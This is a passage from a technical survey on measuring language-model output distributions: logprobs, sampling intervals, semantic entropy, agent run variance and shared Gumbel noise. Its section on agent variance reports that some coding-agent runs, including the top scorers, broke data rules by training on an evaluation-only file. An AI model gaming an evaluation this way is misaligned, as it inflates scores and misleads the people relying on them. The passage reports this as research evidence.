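The mismatch persists in newer models. In the main experiment by Guo and colleagues, each prompt contained a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on that passage. The model had to estimate how many out of 100 readers who had seen only the note would answer correctly, and the permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the multiple-choice question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In a test with 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B gave a letter the highest probability on 118 of them, and the five numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

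Software that uses only the five numbers rescales them to add up to one and returns what looks like an ordinary forecast. Guo and colleagues compared these forecasts with the performance of a reader, the same model given only the note. In pairs of one passage the reader got right and one it got wrong, the forecast was higher for the first only 49 percent of the time, averaged over three Qwen3 models, which is no better than chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised this to 62 percent. Even then, the forecasts had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50 percent.

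Their simplest safeguard is to add up the probabilities of the permitted first tokens before rescaling, and to be suspicious of the score if the total is below one half. All nine models they tested had totals below one half with the original prompt and above it with the prepared opening. A score can still be useful when the total is low. The software library lm-polygraph estimates whether a model's answer is right by showing the model that answer and reading the probability of the token "True". On trivia questions, the three Qwen3 models typically gave "True" and "False" a combined probability below one in ten million. The probability of "True" alone ranked right answers above wrong ones in 47 percent of pairs, but its share of the combined probability did so in 86 percent. The only reliable test of a score is to compare it with what it is supposed to predict.

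In the same experiment, forecasts read from the model's greedy text gave a worse ranking than the token probabilities after the prepared opening. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of the 240 passages, so its text hardly distinguished them.

### Summing over reasoning traces

First-token probabilities show even less when a model reasons before it answers. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Gemma4-31B-it, an open model from Google, gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced it to open with each of its 20 most likely tokens in turn, the share of correct answers barely changed, even though the twentieth token had a probability of about 0.0000003.

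The probability of an answer is then a sum over every reasoning trace that could come before it:

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

Here x is the prompt, r is a trace and a is the answer. The first factor is the probability that the model writes trace r, and the second is the probability that it then gives answer a. The sum has far too many terms to compute.

A single trace usually settles the answer, so the answer token's probability after that trace does not show how likely the model was to reach a different answer through another trace. A trace that ends "so the total is 42" leaves little doubt about the next few tokens. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a response by GPT-3.5 in which the estimated confidence in an answer was about 40 percent at the first token and nearly 100 percent at the last. The second figure is a correct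 reading of p(a | x, r) for that trace, but it does not account for other traces that would have led to other answers.

A mixed estimator handles this by sampling the traces and reading the answers. The researcher draws n traces from the policy at its normal settings, reads the probability of the answer at the end of each one, and takes the average:

p̂(a | x) = (1/n) Σ_i p(a | x, r_i)

Suppose five traces give "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.03, 0.98 and 0.60. The estimated probability of "yes" is their average, 3.57 / 5, or about 0.71. Counting sampled answers would most likely have given three or four yeses out of five, depending on the answer sampled from the last trace. The average should be unweighted because likely traces already appear more often in the sample, and weighting by trace probability would count this twice.

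Statisticians call this kind of replacement, in which an exact expectation takes the place of a random draw, Rao–Blackwellisation. It never increases the variance, but how much it helps depends on the traces. Write q for the probability of yes after a trace and p for its average over traces. The variance of a single sampled answer splits in the same way as the variance of a test score, with traces in place of questions:

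p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The mixed estimator removes the second part, which comes from sampling the answer token, and leaves the first, which comes from sampling the trace. The table below compares three imaginary models that all answer yes about 70 percent of the time, using 100 traces from each.

| Probability of yes after the trace | Var(q) | E[q(1 − q)] | Standard error from counting | Standard error of mixed estimator |
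|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6 points | 0 |
| 0.8 or 0.6, equally often | 0.01 | 0.20 | 4.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.99 in 70% of traces, 0.02 in 30% | 0.198 | 0.013 | 4.6 points | 4.4 points |

The first model behaves like the one-token case, so a single reading is enough. For the second, five traces and their probabilities are about as informative as 100 counted answers. The third is what to expect from a model that reasons at length and then commits to an answer. The mixed estimator is hardly worth using there, because nearly all the randomness is in the traces, which the researcher still has to sample.

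Many interfaces report the probability of the token the model produced, which is "yes" after some traces and "no" after others. Averaging these probabilities therefore doesn't give the overall probability of "yes". For the third model, the average is about 0.97, which measures how firmly a typical trace settles the answer. It would be equally high if the traces split evenly between yes and no.

### Finding the forks

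Token probabilities help to find where in the text the variance between traces arises. A sampled text contains only the tokens that the sampler picked, but the probabilities also show which other tokens it could have picked and how likely each one was.

Bigelow and colleagues call a token a "forking token" if replacing it with another likely token would lead to a very different outcome. To find such tokens, they started from a greedy response and recorded up to ten of the most likely alternatives at each position, ignoring any with a probability below 5 percent. They had the model continue the text 30 times from each alternative and used a second model to extract the final answers. They then combined the answers at each position, weighting each alternative by its token probability. For example, if one token has probability 0.6 and leads to yes 90 percent of the time, and the only other token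 has probability 0.4 and leads to yes 10 percent of the time, the chance of yes at that position is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Once the sampler picks a token, the chance becomes either 0.9 or 0.1.

When GPT-3.5 answered a question about films, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token. There the model wrote the name Mia Sara in its first step of reasoning, and the likely outcome shifted almost entirely to that wrong answer. In a physics question, the model wrote an acceleration of 9.8, although its working led to the correct 8.9. The digit 9 had a probability of 54 percent and the digit 8 had 29 percent. The text alone would not show that the correct digit was the second most likely. Some answers depended on unremarkable tokens, such as whether an opening bracket or the word "by" came next in one arithmetic problem.

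How often this happens varies by task. A statistical test for abrupt changes detected at least one in 63 percent of the questions that asked for the last letters of several names, 43 percent of MMLU questions and none of the questions about coin flips. The study tested only one model, now long out of date, on 30 questions per task, so the rates may not carry over to models that check their own reasoning. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each sampled continuation by its probability, which counts likely continuations twice if the samples came from the model's ordinary distribution.

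Token probabilities can narrow the search for forks but cannot identify them alone. Two synonyms may each have a probability of 0.5 and lead to the same answer, and even very unlikely openings can leave the outcome almost unchanged, as in the Gemma4 experiment. But a position where one token has a probability of 0.999 is seldom worth investigating, because the model will hardly ever take another path there. Testing the remaining positions takes a lot of compute, because it requires generating new text from each one. The full analysis used about a million tokens for each response.

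### What providers reveal

All these methods are available for open-weight models, because anyone who runs the model has the logits, the traces and control of the sampler. The most capable commercial models provide much less access. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support logprobs or custom temperature and top-p values. The November entry for GPT-6.2 mentions no change to this.

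OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, gives the more general rule that developers must remove temperature, top-p and logprob settings from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" option, while Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The rule implies that token probabilities remain available for the first three models with reasoning switched off. But switching it off changes how a model answers, so these probabilities could be far from those the same model gives after reasoning. Outside researchers cannot get token probabilities from Astra and have to rely on samples.

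OpenAI began restricting logprobs before GPT-6. A user on its developer forum quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support logprobs, though the same user got them from GPT-5.1 (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*).

The evidence on other companies is older. In 2025, *MORABLES* could not get log probabilities for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1. R1's weights are public, so a researcher with enough hardware can compute its log probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, a reply to Jiri_Podivin says that Gemini did not yet support log probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. This does not show whether Google's own interface returns them.

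Setting a seed makes a draw repeatable but does not show how probable it was. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide does not mention seeds, and without a documented setting, researchers should not assume that draws are repeatable.

When a service reports probabilities, it matters whether it calculates them before or after applying the temperature. Suppose the reported values are 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no, and the sampler runs at T = 0.5. If the values already include the temperature, the model answers yes 70 percent of the time. If they do not, the researcher has to square them and rescale, which gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84 percent, for yes. *Playing with Temperature and Top-p in Open AI's API*, a post on a personal blog, gives OpenAI's formula as the logarithm of the softmax of the logits, without temperature. This suggests that OpenAI calculates the values before applying the temperature, but a blog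 post is weak evidence, and other services may differ.

It is better to test directly whether a service's reported logprobs include the temperature. The researcher sends the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 0.5 and compares the difference between the logprobs of the top two tokens. In the example, the difference is 0.85 at T = 1. If it is still about 0.85 at T = 0.5, the service reports logprobs from before the temperature is applied. If it doubles to about 1.69, the logprobs already include the temperature.

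## What do repeated samples of one prompt establish?

When a service withholds token probabilities, or a model reasons at length before it answers, a researcher has to estimate the policy by sending the same prompt K times, sorting the replies into answer classes, and taking the share of replies in each class as an estimate of its probability. The standard error of this estimate is easy to calculate if the draws are independent.

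### From a count to an interval

Suppose a model answers yes in 14 of 20 draws. The observed rate p̂ is 0.7, and its standard error is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / K) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.102

or about 10 percentage points. The textbook 95 percent interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, on the assumption that observed rates follow a normal distribution around the true rate. Here it runs from 50 to 90 percent.

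Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this method makes error bars too small when there are fewer than a few hundred results. They picked true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated test results from each, and checked how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 results, the 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer results they contained it even less often. The simulated results represented answers to different questions rather than repeated samples of one prompt, but the mathematics of yes-or-no results is the same.

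The method fails most obviously near 0 and 100 percent. If all 20 answers are yes, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value of 100 percent. A model that answers yes 95 percent of the time will give 20 yeses in 36 percent of such experiments, and in each of those the interval excludes the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The first is the Wilson interval:

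(p̂ + z²/2K ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/K + z²/4K²)) / (1 + z²/K), with z = 1.96

It contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from p itself instead of from p̂. A true rate of 95 percent has a standard error of 4.9 points at K = 20, so it is compatible with 20 yeses out of 20. The other replacement is Bayesian. It starts by treating all rates as equally likely, which after 14 yeses and 6 noes leads to a Beta(15, 7) distribution, and takes the middle 95 percent of that distribution. The two methods agree closely:

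| Yes answers | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 50–90% | 48–85% | 48–85% |
| 19 of 20 | 85–105% | 76–99% | 76–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% |
| 70 of 100 | 61–79% | 60–78% | 60–78% |

Getting 14 yeses in 20 samples does not quite establish that the model prefers yes on this prompt. A model equally likely to answer yes or no would give 14 or more yeses about 6 percent of the time. Seventy yeses in 100 would establish that preference. The same reasoning applies to an answer that never appears. After 0 harmful replies in 20 samples, the Wilson interval for their rate still extends to 16 percent.

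### What independence requires

Each draw has to start from a fresh context. If a researcher asks the question twice in one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second, so the second answer comes from a different distribution.

The service must also generate each reply anew. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) used only open models, which they could run themselves, partly because commercial services may return stored replies without saying so. In the example above, if the twenty replies were ten fresh draws, each returned twice, the standard error would be 14 points instead of 10.

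Each sample also needs new random numbers. Twenty requests with the same seed may produce the same answer twenty times, and a watermark such as SynthID-Text can cause a similar problem.

Finally, the model has to stay the same, which users of a hosted service cannot guarantee. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran coding agents hundreds of times through such services. The study could fix the version of each agent and the name of each model, but the provider could change the underlying software and routing at any time. As a partial check, it compared the first and second halves of one series of runs, and the average scores agreed to four decimal places. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) takes another precaution by logging whatever the provider discloses about the server and model behind each reply.

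Even a weak dependence between draws limits what counting can achieve. If any two draws have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the observed rate is

Var(p̂) = (p(1 − p) / K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.05 and K = 20, the standard error in the example rises from 10 to 14 points. As K grows, the standard error falls toward 10 points but never below it, so a million such draws are no better than 20 independent ones. Draws could be correlated in this way if a provider alternated between two versions of a model from week to week and the researcher collected every draw in the same week. The results would accurately describe that week's version but not the service's long-run behaviour.

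### Several answers to each of many questions

Most tests contain many questions, so the researcher has to decide how many answers to draw for each. Miller shows what the extra answers achieve. If σ² is the variance of a single answer's score on a given question, the average of K answers has variance σ²/K. For a test of n questions, the variance of the overall score is then

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

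where x is the model's expected score on a question. In Miller's first true/false example, where Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, drawing two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third. Four answers reduce it by half and six by five ninths, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance between questions remains. Miller's advice is to choose K large enough to make E[σ²]/K much smaller than Var(x), after which further draws make little difference.

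Treating all the answers as one large sample understates the standard error, because ten answers to the same hard question are all likely to be wrong. With 100 questions and ten answers to each, the formula gives a standard error of 3.2 points, while pooling the 1,000 answers gives 1.6.

A new question also reduces the standard error more than a second answer to an old one. In Miller's example, asking 100 questions twice gives a standard error of 4.1 points, while asking 200 questions once gives 3.5 points. Repeated draws are therefore most useful when good questions are scarce or when sampling noise accounts for the large majority of the variance.

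The second condition often holds when researchers compare two models, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which covers more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang divides the noise in the difference between two models' scores on the same questions into prediction noise, which comes from redrawing answers, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Much of the data noise cancels out because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The two models' prediction noise is independent, so it does not cancel.

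On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, data noise typically contributed less than half as much standard error as prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix 500 real software problems, it contributed about one sixth as much. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter. But the SWE-bench figure comes from two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Such similar models should find nearly the same problems hard, so the ratio is probably higher for two unrelated systems. Averaging over five successive checkpoints in each run, with one answer per question from each checkpoint, increased the measured difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

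The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature thus replaced sampling noise with variance between questions, as expected from Miller's argument against low temperatures. Wang's data come entirely from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for tests of opinions or values.

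Measuring the two parts separately requires a correction when K, the number of answers per question, is small. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of answering each question correctly, so its expected score is the same on every question. The averages of five answers will still vary, with a variance of 0.21 / 5 = 0.042, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference between the questions. The correction is to estimate the within-prompt variance from the repeated answers, divide it by K and subtract the result from the variance of the averages. In Wang's test with five answers per question on MATH500, omitting this correction produced an error of about 70 percent in the estimated data noise, and adding more questions did not help.

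A model's average accuracy can be stable across runs even when its answers to single questions vary a lot. Pinhanez and colleagues asked a set of models each question in MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. Llama-3-8B-instruct had an accuracy of 64.5 percent at a temperature of 0.3 and 61.6 percent at 1.0. At either temperature, its accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs. The share of questions on which it was consistent fell from 79 percent at 0.3 to 50 percent at 1.0. Larger models were much more consistent. Llama-3.3-70b was consistent on 94 percent of questions at a temperature of 1.0.

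### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Counting answers is simple when they are letters or yes and no. With free text, nearly every reply is different, so the researcher needs a rule for which replies belong to the same answer class.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group two answers together if each one implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore count as the same answer to a question about France's capital. They draw ten answers at temperature 1, use a second language model to judge the implications, and calculate the semantic entropy of the groups:

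SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, which the researcher can estimate from token probabilities or simply from the share of answers in the group. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. A split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten answers that all differ in meaning give 2.30.

Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary after they are grouped by meaning, was designed to find questions on which a model makes up an arbitrary answer. When a wrong answer was paired with a right one, the wrong answer had the higher semantic entropy 79 percent of the time, on average across 30 combinations of models and question sets. For entropy calculated from the probabilities of the texts without grouping, the figure was 69 percent. Neither measure can detect an error that the model repeats every time, because consistent answers have low entropy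 whether or not they are true.

The measured variation in a model's answers depends on the rule for grouping them, even when the model's policy is the same. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they list, one gives the year 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. Their rule put the year and the full date in separate groups because the year does not imply the date, so the model was marked as uncertain. From these three answers alone, the entropy would be 0.64. A rule that required only the same year would put all three together and give an entropy of zero. That rule suits someone who wants to know roughly when the service began, while the stricter one might suit a lawyer checking a contract.

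Automatic grouping also makes mistakes. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common comparison tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Models trained to detect implication gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence with the same content. This error makes answers look more varied than they are. General-purpose tools for comparing sentences gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was a copy of the other with the key fact changed, which conceals real disagreement. Hoche and colleagues trained a comparison tool to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact. Using it in existing methods improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests.

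Even with perfect grouping, ten draws tend to underestimate entropy because they miss some of the rarer answers. An answer with a 5 percent probability will be missing from ten draws about 60 percent of the time. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) adapt a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. One of their formulas estimates the total number of groups as kn / (n − f), where n is the number of draws, k is the number of groups seen and f is the number of groups seen exactly once. If ten answers fall into groups of six, two, one and one, the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5 groups, so one is probably missing. Correcting the entropy with a similar formula brought it closer to the value from 100 draws than the uncorrected estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, the correction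 reduced the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80.

### Finding where long runs split

Counting final answers shows how often a model reaches each one, but not when in a long reasoning trace an answer became likely. To find that point, a researcher can cut a finished trace, give the model the text before the cut as the start of its reply, and draw K new continuations. The share that end in a given answer estimates the probability of that answer given the text before the cut. Bigelow and colleagues used a detailed version of this method to search for forking tokens, also trying alternative tokens at each position.

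Suppose 14 of 20 continuations end in yes when a trace is cut just before a certain sentence, and 3 of 20 when it is cut just after. The drop of 55 points is more than four standard errors, so the probability of yes almost certainly falls at that sentence. A drop from 14 to 11 would be only one standard error, too small to support a conclusion. A researcher who compares 50 pairs of cuts should expect two or three to differ by at least two standard errors by chance. If the probability changes mainly in one place, it takes fewer samples to cut the trace in the middle, see which half contains the change, and repeat with that half. Ten rounds are enough for a trace of 1,000 tokens.

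Such splits matter even more for agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1 percent of the run. For DeepSWE-preview with a simple scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools), the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0.

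In one case, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework, at temperature zero. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the opposite outcomes to this small difference in wording.

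But two runs are not enough to show that, because different draws later on might have reversed their outcomes. Restarting each run 20 times from just after the split would test the explanation. If the success rates were 20 and 80 percent, the early wording would matter a great deal. If both were 50 percent, the outcomes would have depended on something later. With an agent, the researcher also has to return the files, and everything else the agent had changed, to their state at the split, or the continuations will start from a different situation.

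### How much agent runs vary

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At the median level of variation they observed, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

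The agent DeepSWE-preview, run with the scaffold used in its training, solved 34.4 percent of tasks in an average run, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent all five times. If every task had the same 34.4 percent chance of success, the last two figures would be 88 and 0.5 percent. If chance played no part, both would be 34.4 percent. The real results lie between these extremes. The agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly never solves others, but its success on many depends on chance.

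The quality of an agent's work on a single task also varies from run to run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the result on a million flights the agents never saw. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested six combinations of agent and model, with 52 runs of each. Among runs that followed the rules, the median standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, while the best and worst combinations' averages differed by only 0.0095. When they compared two agents on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. With a million flights, the scoring error was only about 0.0005, so nearly all of this variation came from differences between runs.

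Repetition also exposed behaviour that a few runs would probably have missed. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on a file meant only for evaluation. At that rate, a batch of ten runs would contain no violation 72 percent of the time.

An agent's environment also adds randomness. A website may load slowly or show different content, and a program that simulates a user may reply differently. In the formula for the output, the input e includes these conditions as well as the server's state. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs of a web agent can have almost the same overall success rate but different results on many individual tasks, and that a single score reflects both the agent's ability and the conditions of that run.

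Researchers can separate these sources of variation by holding one fixed while they repeat another. *ContractBench* (2026) uses a simulated clock so that the environment behaves identically each time. Of 733 pairs of model and task, 86.6 percent gave the same result in every run, and the rest varied because the agents chose different strategies, mostly on a few tasks with tight time limits. Agreement across three runs is modest evidence of stability, because an agent with a 90 percent chance of success would still get the same result in all three runs 73 percent of the time.

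If the grader is a language model, its scores can vary too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, repeated the whole process three times for two models, and the success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Grading the same recorded runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. The grader alone therefore seems to produce about as much variation as a full rerun, although three repetitions are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely.

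### The limit of one prompt

Drawing more samples makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate still applies only to one exact text, at one setting, for one version of the model. If the model in the first example answered yes 14,000 times in 20,000, the interval would narrow to between 69.4 and 70.6 percent. The imaginary model B would answer yes 20,000 times out of 20,000 on most wordings, and those answers would not reveal that it always answers no on the others.

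## What is gained by reusing the same random draws?

A researcher who compares two wordings or two models by repeated sampling has to estimate two rates, each with its own sampling noise. Using the same random numbers for both can cancel much of this noise. This technique is called common random numbers, and *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes it as standard in simulations that compare outcomes with and without an intervention. With language models, it requires a sampler that tends to pick the same token when the random numbers are the same and the probabilities are similar. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max method.

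### The Gumbel-max method

For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into a Gumbel noise value, g = −ln(−ln u). It adds this value to the token's logit, after dividing the logit by the temperature, and picks the token with the largest total:

token = argmax_i (z_i / T + g_i)

Adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit and picking the token with the highest total selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* and show that no other independent noise added to the logits gives the right probabilities.

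If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0 at T = 1 and the random numbers are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50, the noise values are −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. Adding these to the logits gives totals of 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the sampler picks the second token. If a new wording raises the first logit from 2 to 3, the same noise gives totals of 2.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the sampler picks the first token. Because the noise did not change, the change in the logit must have caused the change of token.

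PyTorch's default sampler is a version of this method, according to Corvelo Benz and colleagues. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) store only the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the noise from it when they need it. The state takes a few integers per step, while storing the noise itself would take a value for every token in the vocabulary.

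### Two wordings with the same noise

Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.6 under the original wording of a question and 0.7 under a new wording. With independent draws, the two answers disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. Most of this disagreement is sampling noise, because two draws from the original wording would disagree with probability 0.48.

The model answers no when the noise for no exceeds the noise for yes by more than the gap between their logits, which is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 under the original wording and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 under the new one. The noise difference exceeds 0.41 in 40 percent of draws and 0.85 in 30 percent. If both wordings use the same noise, their answers therefore differ only in the 10 percent of draws where the noise difference is between 0.41 and 0.85, and the change is always from no to yes. This 10 percent equals the difference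 between the two policies' probabilities of yes.

Shared noise would also help distinguish the imaginary models A and B, which are indistinguishable with one independent draw per wording. Model A has the same probability of yes for every wording, so it would give the same answer to all of them in a round of shared noise. Model B's answers would still split seven to three.

Disagreement exactly matches the policy difference only when there are two possible answers. Suppose yes, no and "unsure" have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under one wording and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 under another. Only 20 percent of the probability has moved, from no to "unsure", so a sampler designed for this pair could keep disagreement down to 20 percent. Gumbel-max gives 27 percent. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues prove in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) that no fixed method reaches the minimum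 for every pair of distributions, because it must choose a token from one distribution without access to the other. They also show that the best possible rate of agreement is at most twice the Gumbel-max rate. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) shows that two samplers can come close to the minimum if they exchange some information about their distributions.

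For one-token answers, reading the token probabilities is simpler, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge, so shared noise is more useful for long answers.

### Fewer samples for the same comparison

Corvelo Benz and colleagues use shared noise to compare models, a method they call coupled generation. Their causal model treats the output as a function of the network, the prompt and the noise, so they can swap one network for another and keep the rest the same. Each model's own probabilities don't change, so the average difference between the two models' scores doesn't either. But its variance does. If R and R′ are the two models' scores on a given prompt, then

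Var(R − R′ with independent noise) = Var(R − R′ with shared noise) + 2 Cov(R, R′)

where Cov(R, R′) is the covariance of the scores under shared noise. If the models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws, the covariance is positive and sharing reduces the variance.

If the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 in the earlier example are two models' chances of answering yes, and yes scores 1 and no scores 0, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 with independent noise. With shared noise, the scores differ by 1 in 10 percent of draws and match in the rest, so the variance is 0.09. The reduction of 0.36 is twice the covariance of 0.18. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes 500 pairs of answers with independent noise but only 100 with shared noise.

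Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared noise always helps in this two-answer case, provided both models give each answer some probability. With more than two one-token answers, they prove it only for models that are similar enough. They tested the method on six Llama models, three of them compressed versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, using MMLU questions and ten seeds per question. When they compared the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models on college computer science, sharing noise gave an equally accurate estimate with 40 percent fewer samples. For the most similar models, the reduction reached 75 percent. For very different models, the scores had almost no correlation and sharing made no difference.

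Reusing the same random draws therefore works best when the models being compared are similar. Wang found that in such comparisons, redrawing the answers can add much more noise than the choice of questions.

### Win rates depend on the pairing

Many evaluations ask a judge which of two models gave the better answer and report how often each model wins. Sharing noise can change this win rate even with unlimited samples, because a win rate, unlike an average score, depends on which answers the judge sees together. Suppose "yes" is the better answer, and the models give it with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. With independent noise, the weaker model wins 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 percent of comparisons and the stronger wins 28 percent. With shared noise, the weaker model never wins and the stronger wins 10 percent.

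The stronger model's lead is 10 points either way, but the ranking can change when there are three models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the better answer, first prompt | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of the better answer, second prompt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average win rate, independent noise | 15.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
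| Average win rate, shared noise | 5.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Model 1 ranks last with independent noise and first with shared noise. On average, it gives the better answer 70 percent of the time, more often than any other model. The ranking reverses because ties count for nothing here. If each tie counted as half a win, model 1 would rank first under both methods, because the models' leads over one another are the same with either kind of noise. This fix works when answers have only two grades of quality. With more grades, the ranking can still depend on whether the models share noise.

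The effect also appeared when GPT-4o judged answers to 500 questions from users of a chatbot. The full 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first place under independent noise, but the full model alone ranked first under shared noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage under the usual method may come from the randomness of generation. However, people who compare two chatbots normally see independent draws, so the usual win rate correctly predicts how often they will prefer one. It is less suitable for measuring how far apart the policies are.

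### Replaying noise after an edit

Reusing the noise from one answer can also show what a small edit changes. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for another sentence, but the new name had changed the probabilities enough to alter the plot after that. Lyra's story ends in regret, while Maeve's ends with the return of a lost love.

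In a larger test, the researchers replaced one token in each of thousands of answers and regenerated what followed. The new text was closer to the original when they reused the same random draws than when they made new ones. They also had Llama 3 8B invent 114 people with census details, then changed each person's sex and reused the draws. For most of the men, income stayed the same or fell, and for most of the women it stayed the same or rose. Comparing the two groups' median incomes in the original data would have missed this effect, because the medians were equal. New draws could also reveal the average effect, but it would probably take more of them.

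Ravfogel and colleagues change the model instead of the prompt. They compare what GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B produce before and after an alteration to the network, such as one meant to affect only how the model handles gender, and find that the alteration also changes unrelated text. Because the noise behind an existing text is usually unrecorded, their method samples noise that would have made the original model produce that text, then replays it in the altered model. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to student writing. It recovers noise that would have led a model to write a student's summary, then replays it while prompting the model for a higher-scoring summary, so that the improved version still resembles the student's work.

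Reusing the same random draws gets harder when two answers say the same thing at different word positions. If one answer opens with an extra word, the model picks each later word in it using the draw that it used for a different word in the other answer. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* describes the same problem in simulated epidemics, where one extra infection shifts the random numbers for everything that follows.

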